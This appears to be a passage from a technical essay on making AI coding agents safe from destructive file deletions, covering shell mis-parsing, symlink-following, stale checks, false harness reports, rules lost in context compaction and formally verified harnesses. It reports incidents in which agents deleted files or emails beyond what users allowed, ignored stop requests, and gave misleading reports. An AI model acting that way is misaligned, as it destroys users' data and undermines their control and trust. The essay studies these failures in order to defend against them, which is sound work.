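Let $\rho(p, w)$ be the file or folder that a path $p$ leads to when the world is in state $w$. The guarantee limits the path $p$ in the model's output. What Ana needs is a limit on

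$$\rho(p', w'),$$

where $p'$ is the path that finally reaches the file system and $w'$ is the state of the world at that moment. The translation can therefore fail because some program changes the path, because the path leads out of the folder, or because the disk changes after the harness has checked it. And even if the deletion goes as planned, the harness can give the model a false report of it.

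### When two programs interpret the same text differently

In 2026, a Codex user posted *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* on OpenAI's community forum. The agent had tried to delete a temporary test folder called `qa,comma` with this command:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`

The tool passed the command to PowerShell, which passed it to cmd, an older Windows shell. Cmd then ran `rmdir` to remove the folder. The removal should have finished almost instantly, but the command ran for about 14 seconds and timed out, and almost everything in the user's workspace was gone.

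The user thinks the most plausible explanation is that the folder's name was lost before it reached `rmdir`, which then started deleting the whole workspace. This fits the result, since Windows can't remove the folder a program is working in but can remove its contents. The name could have been lost because of the quotation marks. Many programs treat a quotation mark after a backslash as ordinary text, but PowerShell uses a backtick for this, so it could have ended the quoted text too early. But the backslashes may have come only from how the log displayed the command.

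The user did not reproduce the fault, so mis-parsing remains a hypothesis. A forum reply said that OpenAI had seen similar reports and would escalate this one.

*Claude deleted my one week work!*, a Google forum post by Saw_Moe, describes a similar loss. An agent tried to delete a folder called `[id]` through cmd, and a whole web application disappeared. Commas and square brackets both have special meanings in PowerShell, so the shell may have misread the command. However, the explanation in this case came from the model, and a model's account of what a shell did is weak evidence.

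Joshi calls this class of fault "two readers" and finds it in 11 of the 30 decisions. In one worked example, a harness that runs harmless commands without asking the user recognised them with code written only to find a command's name. When that code split a command into words differently from the shell, the harness could approve one command and the shell could run another. Verdi's server had a related bug that made it split requests at line breaks in a client's own text.

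Joshi's solution is to interpret each command in two ways. To approve a command, the harness needs an interpretation that matches every supported shell exactly, and it asks the user about anything else. To refuse one, it uses a broader interpretation that catches whatever might be dangerous. A single parser can't do both jobs well, because one strict enough to approve commands safely will fail to parse many dangerous ones. The drawback is that the harness asks the user about more odd but harmless commands.

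### When a path leads somewhere else

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given it eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data, and ten went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes without touching the working files.

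In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) reports that the agent found the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote another one to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions (Windows links that look like ordinary folders) that led to the live project. The new script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions themselves in place.

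The script logged 55,550 deletions in a 103-second run. Only 7,332 of the deleted files belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, which developers use to recover earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

A directory link seems to have caused the deletion. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same explanation, but every account is based on the developer's analysis. Antipov found no independent confirmation, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post is gone.

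Whether the model failed depends on what someone had guaranteed about it. The script's intended target was the old mirror, so the model may well have satisfied a guarantee that it would never name a path outside the mirror, but it clearly violated a guarantee that it would never write a script that deletes files outside it. The developer needed the second guarantee, but no one could check it from the script alone, because the same script would have been harmless on a mirror without junctions. All 55,550 deletions also came from a single tool call, so a check on each call would have had only one to examine.

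### When the disk changes after the check

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the deletion happens. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025), unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly named paper, was the first study of this fault in agents built on language models.

Researchers took tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and weren't themselves attacks. In 56 of these, they found that one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it. These 56 tasks are opportunities for a fault, not cases of harm, since many changes between the two calls would do no damage.

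Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the model.

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor compared the agent's calls with a list of risky pairs of tools. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

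With all three together, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. They may count only vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight tasks, which is 12 per cent of 66.

Fusing the calls looks like the most useful defence. If other programs change a file at random, $\lambda$ times a second on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of $\Delta$ seconds is

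$$1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta}.$$

At one change a minute, the chance of a change during the gap is about 2.8 per cent for a gap of 1.70 seconds and 0.12 per cent for 0.07 seconds. An attacker who can choose the moment or keep trying may do much better than chance, so even a short gap leaves some risk. Fusing the check and the action also means that the model no longer decides between them. This works for "delete the file if it is over a year old", which code can decide, but not for "delete the file if it looks unimportant".

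Asking for approval makes the gap longer. If Ana takes ten minutes to answer, a file that changes once a minute will almost certainly have changed by then. The harness should therefore check the file again after she says yes.

Some actions are also risky to interrupt partway. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that when Codex fails to apply an edit, the model sometimes deletes the file and creates it again. The result is correct if both steps finish, but if the user interrupts the agent between them, the file is missing.

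*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers on this fault. One of them found it in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, where a page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

### When the report is false

Suppose Ana asks the agent to copy the photos in her scratch folder to an external drive and then delete the originals. The drive fills up halfway through, but the wrapper reports success. The model then emits a delete call for a path that Ana permits, and half her photos are lost. The false report also breaks the coverage premise, because it makes the next prompt untrue.

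Joshi documents a failure in Crewroom that was reported as a success. When the connection to the model's provider closed before a reply had properly ended, the harness displayed and stored the partial reply as complete. The model would then receive its own unfinished text as a finished reply.

Crewroom also reported failures that had not happened. In one test, the harness reported that a command had timed out at its three-second limit, but the command kept running and finished. In another, a tester pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had stopped before completion, but in all three runs it continued to the end. A model that receives such a report might sensibly run the command again, which does little harm if the command deletes a folder but is harmful if it sends a payment.

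A report can also be true but leave out damage. In a forum thread called *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user posted a command that deleted one project folder, then checked whether that folder still existed and printed "deleted" if it didn't. The user says other files in the parent folder disappeared too, and the check could not have detected this.

Under Joshi's rules for reporting results, the harness should match each result to its call by an identifier, because matching by order can attach a result to the wrong call, as happened to Verdi's clients. The harness should also record a call that changes something before running it. If it crashes before the result arrives, it should tell the model that the outcome is unknown and needs checking before another attempt. Without this third option, a wrapper would have to report a guess as success or failure.

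### When the model asked for the deletion

Other losses begin with the model's output. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, as saying that most cases involved users who had given Codex full access, with the sandbox and the automatic review of risky actions both off. Sottiaux said the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

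In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, for example, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a sub-agent had worked out the value of `$HOME` wrongly and run `rm -rf` on `/Users/mattsdevbox`, the full path of his home directory. Every later program carried out the command as written, so this was a model error that the harness failed to contain. The classification might have been less clear if the command had contained only the variable `$HOME`, because the folder it referred to would then have depended on whether the model's redefinition had taken effect in that shell.

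According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux said the behaviour was undesirable even when users had the protections off. OpenAI planned to change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards. Сизов (2026) reports in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that OpenAI had published a safety document for the model two weeks before release, in which it warned of careless destructive actions and misleading reports to users.

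Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a simpler model error. Claude produced the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` during routine maintenance. The last item is the user's home directory, so a check of the command's text alone could have caught the error. The script that deleted Guillemot's home directory in August also contained a mistake by the model.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent deleted anything. In the Codex thread, one person reported that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac had emptied on the day they first used the app. The session log contained no command to delete it, and the Trash had changed before the agent ran its first command. The person who reported it suspects the app's set-up process. Classifying a loss reliably requires a record of the model's calls and a separate record of what changed on the disk. Most of these reports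 have at most the first.

### Rules for each crossing

Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". Five other kinds of input also enter the harness from outside, and the paper proposes invariants for each of the six. The table lists one invariant for each kind of input, along with that invariant's status in Crewroom.

| What crosses into the harness | Proposed invariant | Status in Crewroom |
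|---|---|---|
| Model output | A command runs without approval only if the harness interprets it exactly as every supported shell would | Does not hold |
| Tool results and web pages | The harness marks outside text as data | Does not hold |
| Project files | A permission in a project file counts only after the user trusts the folder | Passed tests |
| Extensions | Nothing in a folder runs or grants rights before the user trusts the folder | Passed tests |
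| Text from other agents | It never counts as the user's consent | Passed tests |
| Work that starts with nobody present | The harness refuses at once anything that needs approval | Believed, not fully tested |

Of the 83 invariants in the catalogue, 56 passed their tests in Crewroom, 12 are believed to hold, and 15 are unresolved or false. On a 30-item checklist based on them, Crewroom met 11 items, failed 14 and had no test for five. Joshi built the harness, wrote the rules and did the scoring, so these results are weak evidence about other harnesses. But a developer who publishes 14 failures is probably not exaggerating how well the harness works. The invariant about model output, which matters most to Ana, is among those that don't hold.

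### Typed arguments, resolved paths and checked effects

One remedy is for the wrapper to pass the path to the operating system as a typed argument instead of putting it in a command string. The path then stays a single value, so no shell can split it at a space or lose its quotation marks. This wrapper is also short enough to test thoroughly. The Codex user who lost the workspace suggests a similar fix, which is to use PowerShell's own delete command with an option that takes the path literally.

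However, most of these agents deleted files with shell commands or their own scripts, so a safer delete tool would have helped only if they had no other way to delete files. Taking away the shell would protect Ana's files, but a coding agent needs it for much of its work.

Resolving the path before checking it means following every link to find the real location, then checking whether that location is inside the scratch folder. This would catch a link to Ana's documents, the folder called `scratch-backup`, and the path that stopped at `/home/ana`. The Codex user would also refuse any deletion whose target resolves to the workspace itself, its parent folder or a whole drive.

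A link can still change after the check. On Linux, a wrapper can avoid this by opening the scratch folder once, refusing to follow links below it, and deleting files relative to the folder it has opened.

Links inside the target folder need separate treatment. In the case of the 48,218 files, the mirror's own path led to the right place, but the mirror contained junctions. The Codex user's temporary rule, which was to refuse any target that contains links, would have saved the project but also blocked a legitimate job. A better delete routine would remove each junction as an entry in the folder, without following it.

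The most general remedy is to check effects instead of text. A sandbox does this by limiting which files a process can change, whatever command or script makes the attempt. A sandbox that put the deleted files off limits would have prevented the GPT-5.6 deletions and probably the Windows ones. According to Antipov, though, Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. Joshi also points out that sandbox rules typically apply to paths rather than to the files themselves, so a rule that protects a folder must also prevent programs from renaming or moving it or its parent folders.

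Before a large deletion, the harness could list the real location of every file to be deleted. For the mirror, the list would have had 55,550 entries, although the old copy contained only 7,332 files. After the deletion, the harness could compare the rest of the disk with an earlier record to find any missing files that the agent didn't mean to delete. Restoring them requires a backup that the agent can't reach. One of the Codex users recovered everything from a synchronised copy on another device. If the agent sends an email or makes a payment, there may be nothing to restore, so the harness has to check the action beforehand.

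## What memory and summaries do to a guarantee

Even if the harness carries out every call exactly as the model wrote it, the model's next call depends on what the next prompt contains. The memory premise requires every step to leave Ana's rule, and an accurate record of the work, in the agent's memory. This matters because a guarantee about following instructions is conditional. For a rule $r$, a prompt $p$ and an output $y$, it has the form

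$$\text{if } r \text{ appears in } p, \text{ then } y \text{ obeys } r.$$

Suppose a guarantee states that if the prompt contains a rule, the model's output will follow it. If the prompt doesn't contain the rule, the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, so it can hold throughout a task in which the agent repeatedly breaks the rule.

### Where an agent keeps its state

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's state into four stores. The working context is the current prompt. The session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness can keep outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds notes that carry over from one run to the next, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as Ana's disk. Compaction rewrites the working context. A similar process, consolidation, turns past conversations into short entries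 in persistent memory.

Suppose Ana's agent reaches its limit after 200 steps, and the harness prompts the model to summarise its work. The model writes that the goal is to free up disk space, that it has deleted 312 old files from the scratch folder, and that the next job is to delete old installers. All of this is true, but the summary leaves out the rule against deleting files outside the scratch folder. The installers are in Ana's Downloads folder, so the model's next output is a call to delete files there.

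The guarantee only rules out delete calls that name a path outside the scratch folder. The summary contains no delete call, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, even though the model wrote it. To support the memory premise, researchers would need a separate result showing that the model's summaries always keep every rule still in force.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* in Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, and then ran to her Mac mini to end the program.

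Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox and later called this a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was only in the chat. A small trial would probably not have revealed the problem.

The explanation that compaction removed the instruction comes from Yue. Tom's Hardware describes a wiped inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, since those were new. Commenters pointed out that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is a plain "stop", so her messages may have reached the model as ordinary text instead of halting the harness.

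### How often a rule survives

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned this case into an experiment. They gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox, tools to read and delete emails, and almost the same instruction as Yue's. Once the prompt passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted instruction to continue, which did not approve any deletions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it did so after compaction in 30 of them.

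The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so dropping a rule may not be the only way a summary causes harm.

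Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more models. Each task had a rule, some routine work, and a later request that the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models attempted each of nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes. With the full history in the prompt, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes on average, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

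Chen also found that agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it didn't. In some of these episodes, an attacker tried to get the rule removed. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

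A harness can use one model to write summaries and another to act on them. Chen tried this with three models, running each combination 15 times.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on both the summariser and the acting model. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate was 93 per cent when DeepSeek acted and 33 per cent when Claude did, which contradicts Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. A guarantee about the acting model is not enough if another model's summaries determine which rules it receives.

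Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as keeping a customer's social security number private. Models already learn to follow many of those norms in training. Ana's rule is more like the spending limit, because a model wouldn't learn from its training which of her folders is expendable.

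Chen forced the summaries to be short, which makes losses more likely. As Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Wang and colleagues tested much longer histories of about 100,000 tokens. They inserted each of 15 constraints into each of 50 histories, giving 750 instances per compaction method in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. On average, the methods kept 17 per cent of the constraints.

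That average covers a wide range. A method that keeps only the last five turns will lose an instruction from the first turn, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting. In the chat and tool-use settings, the histories also joined separate conversations on similar topics, which may have made an early instruction look out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects.

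### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Agents can lose many of their rules and still do well on long tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran several commercial models in the same harness on jobs that last for hours, such as reproducing a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000.

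In the ProgramBench benchmark, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the harness's instructions were to keep the user's constraints in the summary. The scores don't show this loss because they measure whether the finished program works. An agent that loses track of its progress can reread its files, but it can't recover the rules that way because they were only in the prompt.

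About 36 per cent of the rules remained after ten compactions. If every summary had independently kept each rule with the same probability as the first, only about 3 per cent would have remained. One likely reason for the difference is that models differ greatly. Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, so an average over several models is a poor guide to any one agent.

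Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary kept 81 per cent, far more than in Wang's tests. But many of these constraints described the product itself, and the summaries lost only 6.2 per cent of those. The loss rate was about six times as high for instructions about how to work (35.9 per cent) and for instructions about what not to do or touch (36.8 per cent), and Ana's rule is of the second kind.

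In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that losing a rule made the agents cheat. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

### Memories with too much authority

Memory can also make an agent appear to have permission that nobody granted. Suppose the agent finds the line "the archive folder is safe to delete" in an old text file on Ana's computer, and the harness saves the line to persistent memory without its source. A month later, the line appears in the agent's prompt just as it would if Ana had said it herself.

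Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use the term "authority collapse" for cases where a memory gives a claim more authority than its source justifies. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim, while in the other, the same claim comes from a tool or the assistant and the user never endorses it. They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and at least one memory showed authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, one version of the memory system Mem0 running on GPT-5.5, avoided it by saving none of the 350 unendorsed claims.

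The count of 48 shows that the fault is widespread, but on average only 17.8 per cent of the unendorsed claims gained too much authority. Another 8.2 per cent stayed in memory with their limits intact, and the other 74 per cent never reached memory. Claims that had lost their source were still dangerous, because the models had no way to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. When Zhan and colleagues gave such memories directly to the models, they took the forbidden action 50.3 per cent of the time and the matching permitted action 49.4 per cent of the time.

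Something similar can happen within a single task if a summary contains permissions or rules that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied this in small open models. In one simulated task, a manager approved a name change and later withdrew the approval, but the model's summary still listed the change as approved with a condition. Chu restarted the task from that summary four times, and the model made the change twice. It never made the change when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text.

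Such errors were rare. In the main set of new tasks, false approvals appeared in 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and 1.3 per cent of the other's, and invented restrictions appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent. The true rates may be higher, because the checkers read only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

The evidence that these sentences change behaviour is mixed. Removing false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but Chu chose that analysis after seeing the data. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. For invented restrictions, the test planned in advance found no clear effect. Of 148 runs, the model asked for confirmation in 126 with the unedited summary and in 119 when Chu had removed the restriction.

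OpenAI has seen the problem too. Chu cites its report that some summaries written during training contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's.

The harness's own instructions may be part of the cause. Chu's system prompt included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with an explanation of where approval requirements come from cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions on new tasks from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent.

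### Memories that were once true

A memory entry can be accurate when it is written, come from the right person and still become dangerous later. Ana once told the agent that she didn't mind losing anything in the scratch folder. In June she starts keeping drafts of her thesis there, but the old entry remains.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that remembers which tools work for which tasks, then reversed the right answers without warning. During the reversal, an agent that kept every memory succeeded in 21.0 per cent of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded in 30.9 per cent. Their own system, TEPA, succeeded in 95.0 per cent. It gives each memory a key that identifies its subject, and stops using a memory when enough new evidence under the same key contradicts it.

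The test used simple programs in place of a language model, and the keys always matched. In practice, the harness might file Ana's message about her drafts under "thesis" and the old permission under "scratch folder", and fail to detect the conflict. TEPA also waits for several results before it withdraws an entry. That makes sense for choosing tools, where a mistake means one failed attempt, but Ana could lose her thesis at the first mistake.

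### What a storage system has to prove

Storage software also has to preserve important facts while it rewrites its own records, and a crash can interrupt it at any moment. A proof that it never loses data uses an invariant $I$, such as "the disk holds a complete copy of every saved file". For every state $s$ in which $I$ holds, and every state $s'$ in which a crash during a write could leave the disk, the proof must show

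$$I(s) \implies I(\mathrm{recover}(s')).$$

The invariant must hold throughout each write, not only when the write finishes. Verdi's disk code violated this requirement when it emptied its old snapshot too early.

A harness takes a similar risk if it discards the old conversation before anyone has checked the summary. It would be safer to write the summary, check it against a list of rules, and discard the old text only if every rule is there. If the invariant is "the prompt contains Ana's rule word for word", a simple text comparison is enough. If the summary may rephrase the rule, a person or another model has to judge whether it still means the same thing.

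Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs, including lost constraints and false authority, to test checks that use a model and checks that don't. The checks without a model caught 91.7 per cent of the faults and missed only constraints lost through rephrasing. Adding the checks that use a model raised this to 98.3 per cent. The system was designed to catch the types of fault they planted, so it might do worse on real faults.

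Recovery is also harder for an agent because its state is stored in several places. If Ana restores yesterday's files from a backup, the agent's notes may still list today's work as done. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a harness removed an abandoned line of work from the prompt, but the cache on the model's server still held it. The leftover text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all of them.

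### Pinning, labels and checks before acting

The most direct remedy for lost rules is to keep them out of the summary. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This cut violations to zero in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

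Someone still has to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick them out of the user's messages, and it kept 90 to 95 per cent of them. A list that only grows can also go out of date if Ana changes her mind. If the harness accepts changes, it has to check who is making them. When Chen added a fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules, violations rose to 17 per cent, and a warning that conversation text couldn't override the rules only reduced this to 10 per cent.

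Pinning ensures that the model receives the rule, but the model might not follow it. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion. The harness could instead enforce the rule itself, so that protecting Ana's files no longer depends on what is in the prompt.

The remedy for authority collapse is to store a label with each memory that records what its source can authorise. When Zhan and colleagues tested the whole process, a model identified the message behind each memory, and fixed rules turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while success on permitted tasks hardly changed. Naming the source in the text worked much less well than adding a label. When the researchers supplied the memories directly, models took the forbidden action in 40.5 per cent of cases with the source named, but in 2.7 per cent with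 a correct label as well.

Labels can't restore a claim or rule that was never saved to memory. The scheme also treats everything in the user's messages as authorised, so if Ana pasted a stranger's instructions into the chat, they might count as her own.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a check just before the agent acts. The harness lists the situations, or "worlds", that fit the evidence and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them. Ana's scratch folder might still be disposable, now hold her thesis, or contain a link to her documents. Deleting it is safe only in the first of these worlds, so the harness looks for links or asks Ana before going ahead.

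If $\alpha$ is the allowed chance of wrongly ruling out the true world, and $\beta$ is the chance that it was never on the list, then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action}) \le \alpha + \beta.$$

In a simulation with $\alpha$ set at 5 per cent, SafeCommit acted unsafely in 2.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 41.2 per cent for an agent that assumed the most likely world was the real one. Much of the benefit came from checking anything at all, since one randomly chosen check cut the rate to 4.8 per cent. Even 2.6 per cent is high for an agent that acts many times, because 20 independent actions at that rate carry about a 41 per cent chance of at least one unsafe action.

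The main simulation also always put the true world on the list, so $\beta$ was zero. Losing a rule makes $\beta$ hard to keep small. If compaction has removed Ana's rule and no other record of it reaches the harness, nothing prompts the harness to list a world in which she forbade the deletion.

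## Proving properties of the harness instead of the model

A guarantee about a model's outputs helps Ana only if the right model is running, its prompt contains her rule, and the memory keeps the rule there. A proof that the harness blocks every forbidden effect, whatever the model outputs, would not depend on these conditions and would protect her files even if the model ignored her.

In the notation of the earlier argument, $S$ is the set of worlds in which the agent has destroyed none of Ana's other files. Let $w$ be the world before a step, $y$ the model's output, and $w'$ the world after the harness has decoded and run that output. Someone has to prove that

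$$\text{for every } w \in S \text{ and every possible } y, \quad w' \in S.$$

The identity and coverage premises are no longer necessary, because the argument used them only to show that the model's outputs are acceptable. The memory premise is also unnecessary, except for records that the harness relies on, such as a list of Ana's approvals. Translation and accumulation become harder to establish, since they must now cover every possible call. Mediation is still necessary because a proof about the harness covers only the effects that pass through it.

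The seL4 team treated the programs running on its kernel in much the same way. Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to agents.

### A model that can output anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) studied PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about programs, to model the loop that carries out the agent's actions, then compiled the verified version to Python.

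In the Dafny code, the model is a function with no body. The verifier can assume only that it returns a value of type `Action`, the fixed set of actions that the harness accepts, so any proof must hold for every such value. Verification researchers call this havoc semantics.

Suppose Ana's agent can do only one thing, which is to ask to delete a path $p$, and may delete at most $K$ items. If it has deleted $k$ items so far, the harness responds to the model's action $a$ with the event

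$$e = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Delete}(p) & \text{if } a = \mathrm{Delete}(p),\ p \text{ is permitted and } k < K, \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A boundary event like this represents an effect on the outside world. The policy $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ is a condition on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after it. Here it requires that every deletion name a permitted path and that the count never exceed $K$.

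The first of the two things Dafny has to check is that this specification obeys the policy for every action the model requests, regardless of why the model requests it. If the harness emits a deletion, it has just confirmed that the path is permitted and that $k$ is below $K$, so the new count is at most $K$. If it emits nothing, the count stays the same.

The second is that the code refines the specification, as in the seL4 proof but with two additions. Each step of the code must match a step of the specification that has the same action and a corresponding event. Whenever the specification's step satisfies its policy, the code's step must satisfy the corresponding policy $\Pi_I$.

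The theorem is that if both proofs succeed, then for every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, each step $i$ of the code satisfies

$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}).$$

To prove the theorem, Moon and Varshney feed the same actions to the specification and use induction to match the two runs step by step. The theorem covers every sequence of actions that any model could choose, so it still holds for a more capable model.

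PocketFlow's own policy lets the agent read only paths under a chosen workspace folder and call only tools on a list, and it requires the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. These restrictions are modest. The first covers the path but not the file it leads to, so links still need separate handling. The second limits which tools the agent calls but not what those tools do.

### What Moon and Varshney still trust

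After the proof, the trusted computing base no longer contains the model, its training or its prompts. It still contains the policy, the definitions that match the code with the specification, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small shim that turns the model's text into an `Action`.

It also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface and appears there as an event. This combines complete mediation, which rules out other routes to the disk, with effect faithfulness, which requires each event to describe what really happens. If the event is "delete `notes.txt`" but the program behind it empties the folder, Ana loses her files even though the agent used the interface and the theorem is still true.

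The verifier can also be wrong. Dafny normally relies on Z3, a solver that searches for counterexamples and reports "unsatisfiable" if there are none. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes cases where Z3 and several similar solvers wrongly reported "unsatisfiable", which could make a verifier accept a false claim. Philipp's remedy resembles the seL4 team's check on compiler output. AI agents built small verified checkers that recheck the solver's reasoning, and the checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Those packages used a different verifier, Verus, so the result doesn't cover Dafny, but a similar check could probably work there.

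### Approvals that the agent can spend

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) focuses on actions that are harmful because they happen too early or too often. Gu and Zhu put a gate between the model and its tools and keep the gate's records in a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold marks and transitions add or remove them. A transition can happen only if every place it draws from has enough marks.

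For Ana's agent, a place called "approved" could hold one mark for each approval the agent has not yet used. Ana adds a mark when she approves a deletion, and each deletion removes one. If the place starts empty,

$$\text{unspent approvals} = \text{approvals} - \text{deletions} \ge 0,$$

so deletions can never outnumber approvals. If the model asks to delete a file before Ana has answered, the place is empty and the gate refuses. Once she approves, the model can ask again and the deletion goes ahead. If the model then repeats the request, the gate refuses it, however the model words it. A simple "approved" flag would still be set and would let the second deletion through.

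Marks can also carry data. Gu and Zhu attach a fingerprint of the approved item's contents to the mark, so the agent can't use an approval for one item on another. If Ana approved a deletion and then saved new work under the same name, the fingerprint would no longer match.

The gate runs a call only if the interface recognises it as one of the net's transitions, a validator accepts its arguments, the necessary marks are present, and a supervisor permits it.

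The supervisor is there because the gate can't refuse some events, such as tool results and people's decisions. Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. Nothing may go live during a freeze, but an incident can start a freeze at any time, and in one design a rollout finishes by itself once it has started.

To find the safe states, an algorithm first removes the forbidden ones. It then removes every state from which an event outside the gate's control could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In that design, it removes every state with a rollout under way, so no safe supervisor can permit a release. Gu and Zhu fixed this by adding a separate "publish" step that the gate can block. The net then has 32 reachable states, of which 30 are safe, and the agent can release software.

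The same change could help if Ana asks the agent to stop while it is deleting a large folder. The first call could move the folder to a holding area, and erasing it would require a second call. If Ana said stop between the two, the harness could block the second call.

### From the net to the computer

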